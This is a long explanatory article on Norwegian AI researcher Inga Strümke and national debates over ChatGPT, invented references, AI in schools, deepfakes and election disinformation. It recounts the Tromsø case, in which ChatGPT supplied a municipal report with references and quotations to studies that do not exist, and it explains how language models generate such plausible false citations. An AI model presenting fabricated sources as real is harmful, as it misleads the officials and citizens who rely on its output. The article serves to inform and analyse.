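# Inga Strümke on ChatGPT, deepfakes and democracy in the Norwegian debate

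## Who Inga Strümke is and what ChatGPT changed

Inga Strümke is a Norwegian physicist and AI researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. She wrote the best-selling popular science book *Maskiner som tenker* ("Machines That Think", 2023). Norwegian newspapers and broadcasters have asked her to comment on artificial intelligence since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. She has discussed cheating at school, invented references, faked pictures, election campaigns and, lately, what a democracy needs in order to work.

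She came to AI from particle physics. She took a master's degree in theoretical physics at NTNU and a doctorate at the University of Bergen, according to her SAP PRESS author biography, *Inga Strümke*. NTNU's staff page, *Inga Strumke*, lists her 2019 thesis, *Parameter Scans and Machine Learning for beyond Standard Model Physics*. Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and the Standard Model is the accepted theory of elementary particles. She has also worked on trustworthy AI and auditing algorithms at the consulting firm PwC, according to her Norway Summit speaker biography, *Inga Strümke*.

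She is now an associate professor at the Norwegian Open AI Lab, a research centre at NTNU that has no connection with the company OpenAI. She also works at the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute in Oslo, which lists her as Senior Research Scientist II in its record of an NRK interview with Aasland, Strumke and Wetzer (2026), *Vil ha flere kvinner og mer mangfold i kunstig intelligens*. In Norwegian research titles, "II" usually marks a part-time second job.

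Her speciality is explainable AI, the study of what a trained model has learned and which parts of its input affect its answers. This is difficult because a trained model is a very large collection of numbers with no readable rules. Her papers repeatedly use the Shapley value, a tool from game theory. For example, a medical model might put a patient's risk at 10% with no test results, 30% with test A alone, 20% with test B alone and 50% with both (invented numbers). Test A adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. Test B gets 15 by the same method, and the two together account for the whole rise of 40 points. Strümke and her co-authors have applied explanation methods to models that look for early signs of cerebral palsy in infants and to models that play chess. She also co-wrote a 2021 paper on where Shapley values are misleading.

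Kagge published *Maskiner som tenker* in the spring of 2023, and Strümke presented it at the public library in Trondheim on 8 May, five months after ChatGPT's release. By 2024 it had been on the Norwegian Booksellers Association's bestseller list for a whole year, according to *AI expert*, NTNU's own interview with her. German, Japanese and English editions followed. Strümke also won the Research Council of Norway's 2023 award for science communication, the first NTNU researcher to do so, according to the university's *Communicator of the year*.

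In October 2026 she received the Akademikerprisen, worth 200,000 kroner, from Akademikerne, a confederation of unions for university graduates. According to kode24's *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen* (2026), jury leader Håkon Skard credited her with moving the debate from industry hype and public fear towards critical understanding. Strümke said people should know that AI is not magic, that it can be understood, and that it is the most potent digital technology anyone has made.

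### What changed in November 2022

Strümke had discussed language models in public before ChatGPT. In June 2022 she went on NRK, the public broadcaster, to talk about LaMDA, a Google model that one of the company's engineers had come to believe was conscious. At that time she was still writing a lot about physics for the weekly *Morgenbladet*, including columns on black holes and particle measurements. ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser type a question and get back a page of fluent text. It reached a million users in five days, a figure Strümke cites in the NTNU interview.

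ChatGPT changed what the media asked Strümke to comment on. In the first weeks of 2023, the broadcaster TV2 interviewed her about Microsoft's plan to use a chatbot against Google (8 January), about pupils who had probably used ChatGPT without their teachers knowing (12 January) and about a program meant to catch them (17 January). Some months later, the Norwegian media industry's report on AI, from Mediebedriftene, titled its first chapter "the shock wave". The same report cites a podcast in which Strümke sighed that it might have been easier if AI had stood for "advanced information processing", because people would then fuss less over the words "artificial" and "intelligence".

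Norway has about 5.6 million people, and much of the argument about AI takes place in a few outlets (NRK, TV2, the newspapers *Aftenposten* and *VG*, and the technology site Digi.no) and at Arendalsuka, a week of open political debates held every August in the southern town of Arendal. Article 100 of the Constitution protects free speech and obliges the state to make room for an open and enlightened public debate. Social media already carried a large share of the news before chatbots became widespread. In a talk at the National Library, *Demokrati, valg, propaganda og falske nyheter*, Kalsnes (2025) cited 2023 figures showing that a little over half the population followed news on social media, and that 40% of those aged 16 to 19 found news on TikTok, against 25% of those aged 20 to 24. In June 2023, NRK reported in a story that included an interview with Strümke that one in five pupils used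 ChatGPT for schoolwork. That figure dates from ChatGPT's first school year, so it is best read as a starting point. *Refleksjoner ved inngangen til en KI-revolusjon i høyere utdanning* (Brox and Nierenberg, 2024) describes a large rise in students' use since the launch.

### How a language model writes

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. During training, the program assigns a probability to every possible next word at each point in the text. The developer's software then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. (In practice, the model predicts "tokens", which are often pieces of words.) OpenAI then trained ChatGPT further with the help of people who rated its answers, which is why it replies to a question instead of merely continuing it.

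The program writes by repeating the same prediction. It calculates probabilities for the next word, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. The table shows invented probabilities for a prompt that ends with "The best-known Norwegian study of sleep and school marks is by". The rest of each 100% is spread thinly over thousands of other words.

| Step | The text now ends in | Likeliest next words | Choice |
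|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is by | Hansen 22%, Johansen 19%, researchers 15% | Hansen |
| 2 | is by Hansen | and 40%, an opening bracket 35%, at 10% | an opening bracket |
| 3 | is by Hansen ( | 2016 14%, 2018 13%, 2015 12% | 2016 |

The program chooses as in a weighted lottery, so it could pick the bracket at step 2 even though "and" was more likely. The text now reads "Hansen (2016)", and if the loop continues, it will produce a title, a journal and page numbers in the same way. The program never looked up whether Hansen exists. The surname is common in Norway and the year is a normal one for a study, so both fit the pattern of a reference, which is all the calculation measures. A fluent statement that is false or made up is called a hallucination.

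If the study had been famous, many texts in the training data would have named its author, and that name might have had a probability of 95% at step 1. Here the percentages are low and close together because nothing in the data singles out a right answer. But the program still has to pick a word, and the reader sees only the sentence, so a name picked at 14% sounds as certain as one picked at 95%.

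Each attempt is almost certain to produce some reference, but a second attempt often gives a different one, because the chance of a whole string of words is the product of the chances at each step. "Hansen (2016)" comes up in 0.22 × 0.35 × 0.14, or about 1%, of attempts. Another attempt might yield Johansen and 2018.

Many chat services now use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they first run a search and then give the model the documents they find along with the question. If those documents contain a real author's name, it becomes by far the most likely next word. This makes invented references rarer, but mistakes can still happen. Lasse Ruud, who runs an AI company and is generally enthusiastic about the method, points out in *Strümke har rett om språkmodellen, men overdriver* (2026) that the search can fetch the wrong document and the model can misinterpret the right one.

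In a 2025 Digi.no news item, *Inga Strümke mener folk bruker kunstig intelligens feil*, Strümke says that language models "are made to write good sentences, not to examine reality". Other Nordic academics describe the mechanism in much the same way. Nord University's blog post *Viktigheten av presisjon i KI-debatten* (2026) calls ChatGPT and its rivals statistical text generators and warns against verbs like "understands" and "thinks", an objection that would presumably also apply to the title of Strümke's book. The word "hallucination" has a similar problem, since it suggests a mind that sees things. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Kunstig intelligens er ikke magi*, people would call such output rambling if it came from a human.

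### Deepfakes, disinformation and recommendation systems

Three more terms come up often in Strümke's interviews. A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to do or say something they never did. In March 2023, *Aftenposten* interviewed her about an early case, a set of pictures of the Pope in a Balenciaga jacket.

Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose, while misinformation is passed on in good faith. People who shared the papal jacket image because they thought it was real were spreading misinformation. Anyone who knew it was fake and shared it to discredit the Church would have been spreading disinformation. Both can occur without AI, for example through a false rumour typed by hand or a genuine photograph with a false caption.

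A recommendation system is software that chooses what each user of a platform sees next, based on that user's past behaviour. Roughly, the platform collects the posts it could show, estimates how likely the user is to click on each one, watch it to the end or comment, turns those estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Whatever the user does next becomes data for the following round. Kalsnes writes that the score draws on signals such as the user's history, what is popular and what friends like, and that the platforms change these systems often. A recommendation system decides who sees what other people or programs have made, but it need not produce any text or pictures itself.

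### From "megaproblem" to the prize speech

The table lists some of Strümke's public statements and appearances, each labelled by type of source. Most of the dates up to spring 2025 come from the NTNU staff page.

| Date | Occasion | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | NRK's morning news, on ChatGPT | Television interview |
| 8 December 2022 | "ChatGPT – Et megaproblem" in Dinside, part of the newspaper *Dagbladet* | Web interview |
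| 8 May 2023 | Launch of *Maskiner som tenker* | Her own book |
| 31 January 2024 | NRK story in which experts expect 2024 to be the year of deepfakes | News story with several experts |
| 2024 | "Dear student: AI tools fool us both" in *Aftenposten* | Her own opinion piece |
| 2024 | NTNU interview on the EU's AI Act, with some remarks on elections | Interview produced by her employer |
| 15 March 2025 | Panel in Trondheim on AI, elections and democracy | Public discussion |
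| 2025 | "Why language models drive me up the wall" in *Aftenposten* | Her own opinion piece |
| 2025 | Digi.no on how people misuse AI | Short item relaying an NRK interview |
| 18 July 2026 | Digi.no on AI agents and master's students | Press interview |
| August 2026 | Debate at Arendalsuka with the technology founder John Markus Lervik | Live debate, retold in an opinion piece |
| 22 October 2026 | Speech at the Akademikerprisen ceremony | Her own text |

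These sources are not equally good evidence of what Strümke thinks. Best are the texts she wrote herself, such as the speech in Akademikerne's *Inga Strümke*, which argues that democracy has rested on "friction", her word for the cost in time, skill or labour that has limited what people can do in public life. (She told the audience that out of respect for them she had not used ChatGPT to write it. She had used Copilot. Then she took that back too.)

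Headlines are weaker evidence. A dash in a Norwegian headline often marks speech, so "megaproblem" may well be a quotation, but a single word gives little indication of which problem the speaker meant. Wording can also change within one article. In the Digi.no interview by Trong-Johansen (2026), *Inga Strümke*, the headline attributes to Strümke the claim that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are far better than most of the master's students. In the line beneath it, the claim is that AI is better than an ordinary master's student, which covers AI in general rather than just agents and implies a smaller gap.

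Strümke has run into this herself. In June 2024, when she was urging people to consider leaving Facebook, the magazine *KK* reprinted a TV2 article about her. According to her staff page, the reprint carried direct quotations "after misquotations". In interviews, then, direct quotations deserve more weight than the journalist's summary. The same applies to Ruud's account of the Arendalsuka debate. He quotes a short exchange between Strümke and Lervik word for word, but the interpretation of what each of them meant is his own.

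## Relying on language models at work and in school

Strümke told the newspaper *VG* that ChatGPT is "a language model, not an information model" and that different wordings of a question can bring different answers. Ruud quotes the line in his opinion piece on the Arendalsuka debate. The distinction matters most when there is no answer. If nobody has written the study a user is looking for, a library catalogue returns an empty list, but a language model still calculates a likely next word and may well give the user a title and a year for a study that doesn't exist.

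In 2024 a journal for the offshore industry asked Strümke how people can trust decisions from a technology they do not fully understand. She rejected the question. "Trust is something you have in players," she answered in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Intelligence explained*, meaning actors, which do not yet include machines. She compared asking whether to trust a model to asking whether to have confidence in a quadratic equation.

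The comparison holds for blame, since nobody holds x² − 5x + 6 = 0 responsible for anything, but it fits reliability less well. Anyone can check the solutions 2 and 3 by putting them back into the equation, whereas a reader who wants to check a chatbot's sentence about a study has to find the study.

People also rely on lifts and thermometers without trusting them in Strümke's sense, because somebody has tested them and somebody is liable if they fail. Her position therefore allows the use of language models at work, provided that a person answers for the result. Explaining the model does not remove that need. The journal also prints a passage from *Maskiner som tenker* in which Strümke, who specialises in explaining models, compares simple explanations of complicated models to drawing a cube as a square. Such explanations have to leave something out, and somebody has to decide what.

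### The Tromsø school report

In February 2025 the northern municipality of Tromsø, which had to cut several hundred million kroner, proposed closing eight schools. In *Skolen min*, Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026) describe how their newspaper, iTromsø, investigated the proposal. Parents and staff complained at public meetings that the analysis was thin. Then teacher educators at the University of Tromsø noticed that they could not find several of the works in the reference list. The journalists searched library catalogues and rang the listed researchers, who told them that the references and quotations did not exist.

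iTromsø published the story on 27 March. The municipal director admitted that staff had used AI as an aid, and the director responsible for schools resigned, according to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*. The municipality withdrew the report. It also refused to hand over the ChatGPT logs, until the county governor decided that Norway's freedom of information law covers them. The several hundred pages of logs showed, among other things, that the project leader had told ChatGPT *not* to quality-check text and sources. The consulting firm PwC investigated and found that the municipality had no systems, no training and nobody in charge of responsible AI use.

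Besides the problem with ChatGPT, Giske and colleagues list about 100 arithmetic errors and several pages copied from older research without credit. Someone had warned about faulty sources two months before the report came out.

Strümke responded to the case by telling NRK that anyone whose job is to write a report should write it themselves, and that it makes no difference whether a friend or an AI wrote it instead. Digi.no, paraphrasing the interview, reported that she blames human laziness. She also said that AI creates extra work because people have to check all the text.

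Her rule is about honesty more than accuracy. An official who passed off a flawless AI-written report as their own would break it, and the copied pages in Tromsø break it just as much as the invented studies do. The rule is harder to apply when officials draft a document, consultants contribute and a director signs it. Whether the claim about extra work holds depends on the task. One person could look up the 18 references in the Tromsø report in an afternoon, but checking whether the report was right about what a closure would do to a particular fishing village takes about as long as doing the analysis properly.

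In October 2026 Strümke told Christensen and Eritsland (2026), in *Surrehuer og supermennesker*, that it seems completely wrong to her to base decisions on anything other than "kunnskapsgrunnlaget" (the knowledge base), which was also the title of the Tromsø document with the invented references.

### Can a controlled system remove the uncertainty?

iTromsø, the newspaper that exposed the report, had used a language model too. Before the proposal came out, its staff built a tool for searching thousands of pages of municipal documents. A second, more precise program re-sorted the passages the search found, and each answer came with references the journalist could open and check. Giske and colleagues used the tool to work out what each school cost per pupil. The municipality later copied those figures into its own report.

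John Markus Lervik, founder of the industrial software company Cognite, defended this kind of system against Strümke at Arendalsuka in August 2026. "You don't get rid of its being a probabilistic system," she said, in Ruud's account. "Yes, you do," Lervik replied, adding that the language model can organise the work while the answers come from the company's own controlled data.

Ruud sides with Strümke on the model and mostly with Lervik on what companies can build around it. He gives the example of an employee who asks how much the customer Hansen owes right now:

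1. The language model reads the question and turns it into a request to the accounting system.
2. The accounting system, which is ordinary software, looks up the balance and returns 143,762 kroner.
3. The language model writes a sentence around that number.

Ruud writes that the sentence can vary but the balance should not. This is stricter than fetching documents for the model to summarise, because the number comes straight from a record.

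Each step can still go wrong. The company may have four customers called Hansen, and "owes" could mean every unpaid invoice or only the overdue ones. The accounts may lack a payment that arrived this morning. The model could also miscopy the number, unless the programmer has the software insert it directly. Suppose the model picks the right customer and the right kind of balance 99 times out of 100 (an invented rate). A company that asks 1,000 such questions a day would then get about ten wrong balances daily, each a real figure from the accounts and exact to the krone.

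So Strümke's sentence is literally true of Lervik's system as long as a language model interprets the question. Lervik is right that the uncertainty can become small, and that a company can keep it away from the number itself. Ruud worries that Norwegian managers will conclude that language models give more or less random answers, but Strümke doesn't say this in anything he quotes, and a probabilistic program can still pick the right word 99% of the time.

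How much a workplace gains from connecting a language model to a database depends on the questions it needs answered. A customer's balance is stored in one place and has one correct value. In Tromsø, a system that could cite only works in the library catalogue would have prevented the invented studies. But no database contains the answer to which schools a town should close. Ruud himself wants a human to make the final decision when the consequences are serious enough.

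### Counting wrong answers

A factual quiz can measure something very close to the difference between a language model and a library catalogue. The tester takes all the questions the model did not answer correctly and calculates its guessing rate, which is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

Readers can easily mistake this rate for the share of all answers that are wrong. The table shows two invented models, each asked 1,000 questions.

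| | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Model B | 300 | 630 | 70 | 10% |

Model A gives fewer wrong answers because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge to fill with guesses. Its 60 wrong answers are still a problem for the user because nothing marks them as wrong, whereas Model B mostly gives no answer when it lacks the information.

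Strümke's statement to *VG* describes Model A well. It fits Model B less well, because Model B declines to answer more often, much as the catalogue returns an empty list. The statement's accuracy therefore depends on which language model is used.

Retrieval gives a model information it might otherwise make up. Giske and colleagues report that re-sorting the retrieved passages made their tool's answers far more precise and reduced the risk of hallucination, which supports Lervik's view. They still wanted references with every answer so that journalists could check it, and this checking is the extra work Strümke warns of.

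### Schools after the launch

Strümke blamed OpenAI for the lack of a controlled system around ChatGPT when it reached schools. In 2023 she told the business daily *Dagens Næringsliv* that it was "completely irresponsible" to release ChatGPT without first giving the education sector, among others, a chance to get to know it. Norwegian SciTech News repeated the remark in *Can exams be fair with the broad availability of ChatGPT?*. She was criticizing how ChatGPT was launched, and in the same interview she called the technology extremely useful when people use it correctly and within reason.

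A warning might not have helped much. Lektorlaget, a Norwegian teachers' union, asked the education minister for guidance on 17 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. A year later the union was still waiting for national rules. In Lektorlaget's *Etterlyser handling for ChatGPT-bruk i skolen*, union leader Helle Christin Nyhuus said that cheating had become widespread and that pupils were missing important teaching. Some counties and municipalities had banned AI while others had embraced it. The government had offered training packages for teachers, but Nyhuus thought these could not solve the problem.

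Siw Olsen Fjørtoft, a researcher at the institute SINTEF and a former upper secondary teacher, had argued the opposite in *VG* in February 2023. In *Fear of new technology in schools is exaggerated*, she wrote that pupils could already get essays from relatives or buy them online, so ChatGPT offered no new opportunity to cheat. She wanted national rules for centrally run exams and thought municipalities and schools should decide the rest. She also thought it better for pupils to try the technology in a classroom than to learn about it entirely on their own.

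Fjørtoft and Strümke agree that handing in someone else's text is cheating, whoever or whatever wrote it. But Fjørtoft's comparison of ChatGPT to a bought essay or a helpful aunt leaves out that an essay costs money and an aunt will not write one every week, and that ChatGPT removed both limits. She was also badly wrong when she wrote that media interest was already fading and that another exciting app would soon come along.

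Three years later, in a national survey from autumn 2025, 73% of primary and lower secondary schools and 93% of upper secondary schools used AI tools, but only 25% and 52%, respectively, had a plan for them. Marti, Rønning and Johansen (2026) cite these figures in *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* and add interviews with 27 principals, which give depth but cannot show how common a view is. Nearly all the principals at lower and upper secondary schools said that AI had changed how teachers assess pupils. Teachers set less written homework and held more oral assessments, partly because of new assessment rules unrelated to AI. Several principals said the initial panic about cheating had passed.

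The findings give both camps some support. Schools did adapt locally, as Fjørtoft expected, and most of the principals were optimistic, especially about adapting lessons to each pupil. Several also thought AI could free up teachers' time, whereas Strümke sees extra work. But Marti and colleagues also heard repeated calls for clearer guidance, which Lektorlaget had already asked for. Some principals feared that strong pupils would learn to use the tools well while struggling pupils fell further behind.

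### Near ban or recommendation?

On 19 June 2026 Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced a national policy on generative AI in schools, which Reuters described as strict in *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026). According to *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn* (Stan, 2026), the policy bars pupils aged 6 to 13 from using it and allows pupils aged 14 to 16 to use it only under a teacher's supervision.

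The Norwegian coverage was milder. Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* (2026) reported that the government had asked the Directorate for Education and Training to issue national *recommendations*. Lower secondary pupils should use AI cautiously, and upper secondary pupils should learn to use it well before further study or work. Pupils who need AI-based tools, for whatever reason, can keep them. Elster's *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen* (2026), written for NRK, reported that the aim was to shield the youngest from using AI *themselves* in schoolwork, which seems to leave teachers free to use it. The directorate's 2025 advice had left most of the judgement to schools and municipalities, so this was still a real shift towards Lektorlaget's position, almost three and a half years after the union first asked.

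In Parliament, three Conservative members had pushed in the same direction, proposing age-adapted guidelines, secure browsers for written tests in every school and changes to exams, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 268 S (2025–2026)*.

One of Støre's two reasons was falling results in the international tests PISA and PIRLS, with one Norwegian pupil in four reading below the OECD's minimum level. These results are a good reason to protect basic skills, but chatbots cannot have caused the fall, because the newest rounds available that June dated from 2022 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

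Støre's other reason was research showing that uncritical use of AI makes pupils more likely to skip important steps in learning. The government's committee on AI in higher education had raised a similar concern about students (Utvalget om kunstig intelligens i høyere utdanning, 2025). It saw individual feedback, tailored explanations and practice in simulations as the main benefits. The main danger it saw was that students would leave too much to the program and slip into "(meta)cognitive laziness", where they stop thinking hard and stop checking whether they have understood.

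Støre and the committee both describe a risk, not a measured loss of learning. Simply comparing the marks of pupils who use chatbots a lot with those of pupils who do not would not show whether chatbots reduce learning, because the heavy users may have been struggling already.

The worry about skipped steps gives some support to Strümke's advice to write your own text, but it does not show that keeping AI away from a ten-year-old improves reading. Education minister Kari Nessa Nordtun also saw some basis for the principals' hopes. She told Digi.no's news agency source that good AI, used well, can help in some situations, such as language teaching and individually adapted lessons.

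### Why people should still know things

In 2023 an NTNU researcher told Norwegian SciTech News that students could not yet rely on ChatGPT to get good grades. The university advised teachers to set tasks on recent Scandinavian literature, which chatbots probably did not know, and to use images and sound, which they handled poorly. In a July 2026 headline, Trong-Johansen reported that Strümke called AI agents far better than most master's students. Although this is only a headline, it raises the question of why a university should keep training people to do what a program does better.

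Strümke took up that question in her prize speech in October 2026. She mentioned 700 manuscripts of AI-generated solutions to old problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, which OpenAI had released on 6 October, and said this was more than she could expect to write in a lifetime. She noted that nobody had confirmed the proofs and that they might rely too heavily on other mathematicians' work, as critics had said of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a few weeks earlier. (A computer had checked the Navier–Stokes proof, and the dispute is about credit.) She then set the doubts aside and asked what happens if AI really can understand something new about the world.

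According to Akademikerne's report of her speech, Strümke asked, "When is knowledge valuable?" It might be valuable when somebody can use it, or simply because people have it. A physicist could read the answer off a screen and lose nothing if only use counts, but a theory of the universe that no human understands would be a poor sort of success if having knowledge matters too. Strümke left the question open, but said she believes that "knowledge in the heads of people" is more important than ever. She also told her audience of academics that they like things to be a bit difficult, or they would have chosen other jobs.

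That last remark will not persuade a student who just wants to pass. The Tromsø case is a more practical argument, and it applies even to someone who only wants to use the tools. The reference list looked normal and got past the people who had ordered the report. The teacher educators caught it because they knew their field well enough to wonder why they had never come across those studies.

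## Deepfakes, disinformation and elections

Unlike the teacher educators in Tromsø, a voter who sees a short video of a party leader on TikTok has no reference list to check, and often only a few seconds before the next video starts. Strümke discussed such voters in her 2024 interview with NTNU, though some of the argument there comes from others.

### The argument in the 2024 interview

The two English versions of the interview are Norwegian SciTech News' *The danger of AI is that it's so good* (2024) and an edited text that NTNU placed on the website Science Norway. Together they contain a five-step argument voiced by different people.

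| Step | Whose words |
|---|---|
| Influencing an election campaign no longer takes a large organisation | Strümke, quoted: "All you need is enough computers." The journalist adds the examples of deepfakes, altered images and fake news |
| Senders can fit their messages to individuals or groups | The journalist |
| Conflicting claims bombard people until they are fed up, as in a typical Russian propaganda strategy | Strümke in one version, the journalist in the other |
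| People grow tired and passive | Strümke, quoted: "digital fatigue", "a pacifying effect" |
| Populists with simple messages and a convenient enemy gain ground | The journalist |

Strümke does not mention deepfakes in the quoted words of either version, and this affects what would count as evidence for or against her. A deepfake is usually meant to make people believe something false, but conflicting claims can wear people out even if nobody believes any of them, and a sender can produce them as plain text, some of it true. If Strümke is right about fatigue, the evidence would be voters who avoid the news or stop trusting it, most of which a count of fake videos would miss.

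The journalist's inference about populists is the least well supported. A tired voter might turn to someone with a simple message, but might also stay home on election day or go back to a newspaper, and the interview contains no evidence on which is more common.

Strümke said she was "still undecided" whether all this was completely new, though it was "different than before". The journalist points out that looks and lies have always mattered in politics, citing Richard Nixon, who appeared on television without make-up in 1960 and lost to John F. Kennedy.

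She has written little about election fakes elsewhere. She was one of several experts in NRK's January 2024 story about a coming year of deepfakes, but the publication list on her NTNU staff page, which runs to spring 2025, has no article by her on the subject. The list includes a *VG* interview about a publisher that recreated the voice of the novelist Knut Hamsun, and a 2021 paper on "DeepFake electrocardiograms", artificial heart recordings described in the title as good news for patients' privacy. SINTEF's *Deepfake is threatening trust in society* opens with the question of whether people will be able to trust text and images, but the researcher who answers it is Viggo Tellefsen Wivestad, not Strümke.

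### What cheap writing changes

If a person needs five minutes to write a campaign message, writing 1,000 of them, each for a different small group of voters, takes about 83 hours, or a little over two working weeks. A language model can write them in an afternoon, and several copies running at once can do it in minutes. The Norwegian government's *Strategy for Strengthening Resilience to Disinformation (2025–2030)* likewise says that generative AI has made spreading disinformation easier and cheaper. It also says "more effective", but that does not follow from the lower cost.

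The sum leaves out how many people read the messages and whether they believe them. If each message reaches 20 people and one reader in 1,000 changes their vote (both invented numbers), the 1,000 messages change 20 votes. Using a language model to write 10,000 messages does not bring in more readers, and the campaign would need ten times as many readers to change 200 votes.

### The calmer view

In June 2024 the Norwegian government appointed eight researchers and practitioners to the Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Elections, to learn from that year's elections abroad before Norway held its own in September 2025. The group, which included Bente Kalsnes, whose talk on social media and news was mentioned earlier, visited four countries and collected briefings from Norwegian embassies. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Elections* (2025), concluded that AI had so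 far mainly reinforced existing threats. It also warned against overstating AI's importance, because exaggerated fear can itself make people suspicious of what is true.

Evidence from 2024 supports them. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 11 viral cases of AI-made disinformation and deepfakes around the European Parliament and French parliamentary elections combined. In the weeks before the European vote, about 4% of the disinformation that fact-checkers investigated was AI-generated. People the group met in Finland gave it the clear impression that generative AI had not played a major role in the presidential election there. *Artificial intelligence in the super election year of 2024*, a policy brief from the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), reaches much the same conclusion, that AI was not decisive and that AI-made disinformation confirmed people's existing views more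 than it changed them.

Buvarp and Sivertsen (2025) studied election interference in 2023 and 2024 for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment in *Valgpåvirkning i 2023 og 2024*. Russian operators ran French-language media channels and used AI to generate news for them, but the researchers judged that the operations against France had limited impact, according to Science Norway's *Think twice, especially if something provokes strong emotions or seems extreme*. But they expected generative AI to make later operations more sophisticated.

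Research from before the chatbots gives a reason for these modest results. Lecture slides on the University of Oslo website cite one study in which less than 1% of people read 80% of the disinformation and another in which 0.3% of users spread 80% of the fake news. The slides also cite research suggesting that most people do not believe what they read online, and that people overestimate how gullible others are.

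If this is right, disinformation was never in short supply. Anyone who wanted false stories about a politician could already find more than they had time to read, so a machine that writes more of them would mostly reach the same small audience. This is a serious objection to Strümke's remark about computers because it implies little effect even if she is right about cost.

But the evidence for this objection is limited. Both figures come from American Twitter users, and according to the slides, far too many studies look at the United States and social media. Researchers usually count links to websites already known for false news, so they would miss a message written for 50 people in one town. The 4% has a similar weakness, because it is a share of what fact-checkers chose to examine, and text written by a language model is hard to recognise.

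The Expert Group also lists mechanisms from the NTNU interview, tailored messages and an overflow of AI-made content, among the ways AI could threaten an election. Its main worry about the overflow was that citizens might stop trusting *each other* to be well enough informed to vote. It therefore disagrees with Strümke mostly about how much had happened by the end of 2024.

Norway started with high trust in its elections. In the 2023 election survey, which the group cites, more than half of voters gave a score of 10 out of 10 when asked whether officials had conducted the election correctly. Among non-voters, 17% chose the middle of the scale, compared with 6% of voters. If fatigue rises, figures like these should fall, although trust in how an election is run is only part of what Strümke was talking about.

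### Romania

Romania's presidential election troubled the Expert Group most. Călin Georgescu, a little-known extreme-right candidate, won the first round in November 2024 after a surge on TikTok, and the constitutional court annulled the result. Analysts at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, estimated that Georgescu had 1.4 billion views on the platform worldwide. Organisers coordinated the campaign on Telegram and paid influencers, who did not disclose their connection to it, to share content that helped him, often without naming him.

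The group could not establish how far AI was used to make the content. The Romanian campaign gained reach partly by paying people, which fits badly with the claim that a campaign needs only enough computers. The case fits better with Strümke's worry about platforms, since TikTok's recommendation system also helped spread the videos, and the group counts such systems as an older kind of AI.

### Real videos under suspicion

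The most detailed Nordic count comes from *AI-kloner og falske valgplakater* (2025), a report by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati in the Danish digital ministry. Two analysis firms monitored Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok for the report from 5 May to 9 June 2024, the day of the European election. They collected posts and comments from 2,198 politicians' pages and 484 media pages, as well as from searches for candidates and election terms, then selected those in which a user had written words such as "fake", "deepfake" or "AI-generated".

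This left 3,517 posts, videos and comments, of which 654 specifically mentioned deepfakes or AI-generated material, but the analysts found only five political deepfakes. They also found 14 "cheapfakes", which people make with simple editing. In one, someone had changed the foreign minister's slogan on a campaign poster from "Change from the centre" to "Change with Islam".

Danish politicians published the two most discussed deepfakes. Both were about the abolition of a public holiday, one from the party Liberal Alliance and one from Morten Messerschmidt, leader of the Danish People's Party. The other three showed foreign politicians, and Danish users shared them as part of the debate about deepfakes.

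The same search found many more accusations of fakery than actual fakes. Users accused news media of fake news or deepfakes 69 times and politicians at least 20 times, and called other users' profiles fake 178 times. Climate sceptics dismissed a genuine campaign video of the politician Villy Søvndal in the Arctic as a deepfake. When Messerschmidt posted a real video of Marine Le Pen endorsing his party's lead candidate, a user questioned whether it was genuine and pointed to the party's earlier deepfake of the prime minister.

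The count of five deepfakes supports the Expert Group, though the method could only find fakes that somebody had called fake and would have missed one that fooled every viewer. The accusations support the part of the interview about fatigue and distrust, but more weakly than the totals suggest, because many users wrote "deepfake" as an insult or a joke. One wrote that the candidate Stine Bosse must be a deepfake, since no real person could be so stupid. People were also calling things "fake news" long before they could make a convincing video at home, so without a similar count from an earlier election, nobody can tell how much of the suspicion AI has added.

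Politicians can exploit such doubt. Wivestad describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss real events as fake. In 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at an airport, despite overwhelming evidence that the crowd was there. In Forskning.no's *Vi kan rett og slett ikke vite hva som er ekte*, Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen, one of the two defence researchers, says he thinks the mere existence of such good AI is making people lose trust in everything they see on a screen.

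This creates a problem for anyone who warns about fakes, including Strümke. The slides at the University of Oslo cite studies in which fear of disinformation led to distrust of politics, weaker faith in democracy and more support for censorship. A warning that teaches people to doubt every video can therefore help propagandists. Advice on checking videos also goes out of date. The NTNU interview came with an AI-made portrait of Strümke that had at least six fingers on one hand, a typical mistake at the time. Wivestad told people to count fingers but admitted that such tips would not last.

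### Fake profiles that were real people

On 10 August 2025, ahead of Norway's parliamentary election in September, the Israeli company Cyabra reported that 269 fake profiles on X were attacking Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre, and that they made up over a third of the profiles it had found spreading a negative image of him. A coordinated campaign on that scale would have been good Norwegian evidence for Strümke's remark about computers.

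Faktisk.no's *Israeli AI firm claims fake profiles targeted Norwegian PM* examined the 12 posts that Cyabra had used as examples. At least four came from real people. One was Chris Vonholm, who used his full name and picture and confirmed that he had called Støre a "pathetic little man". Another called himself only Martin, but the journalists worked out his address within an hour from photographs taken in his neighbourhood and out of his window.

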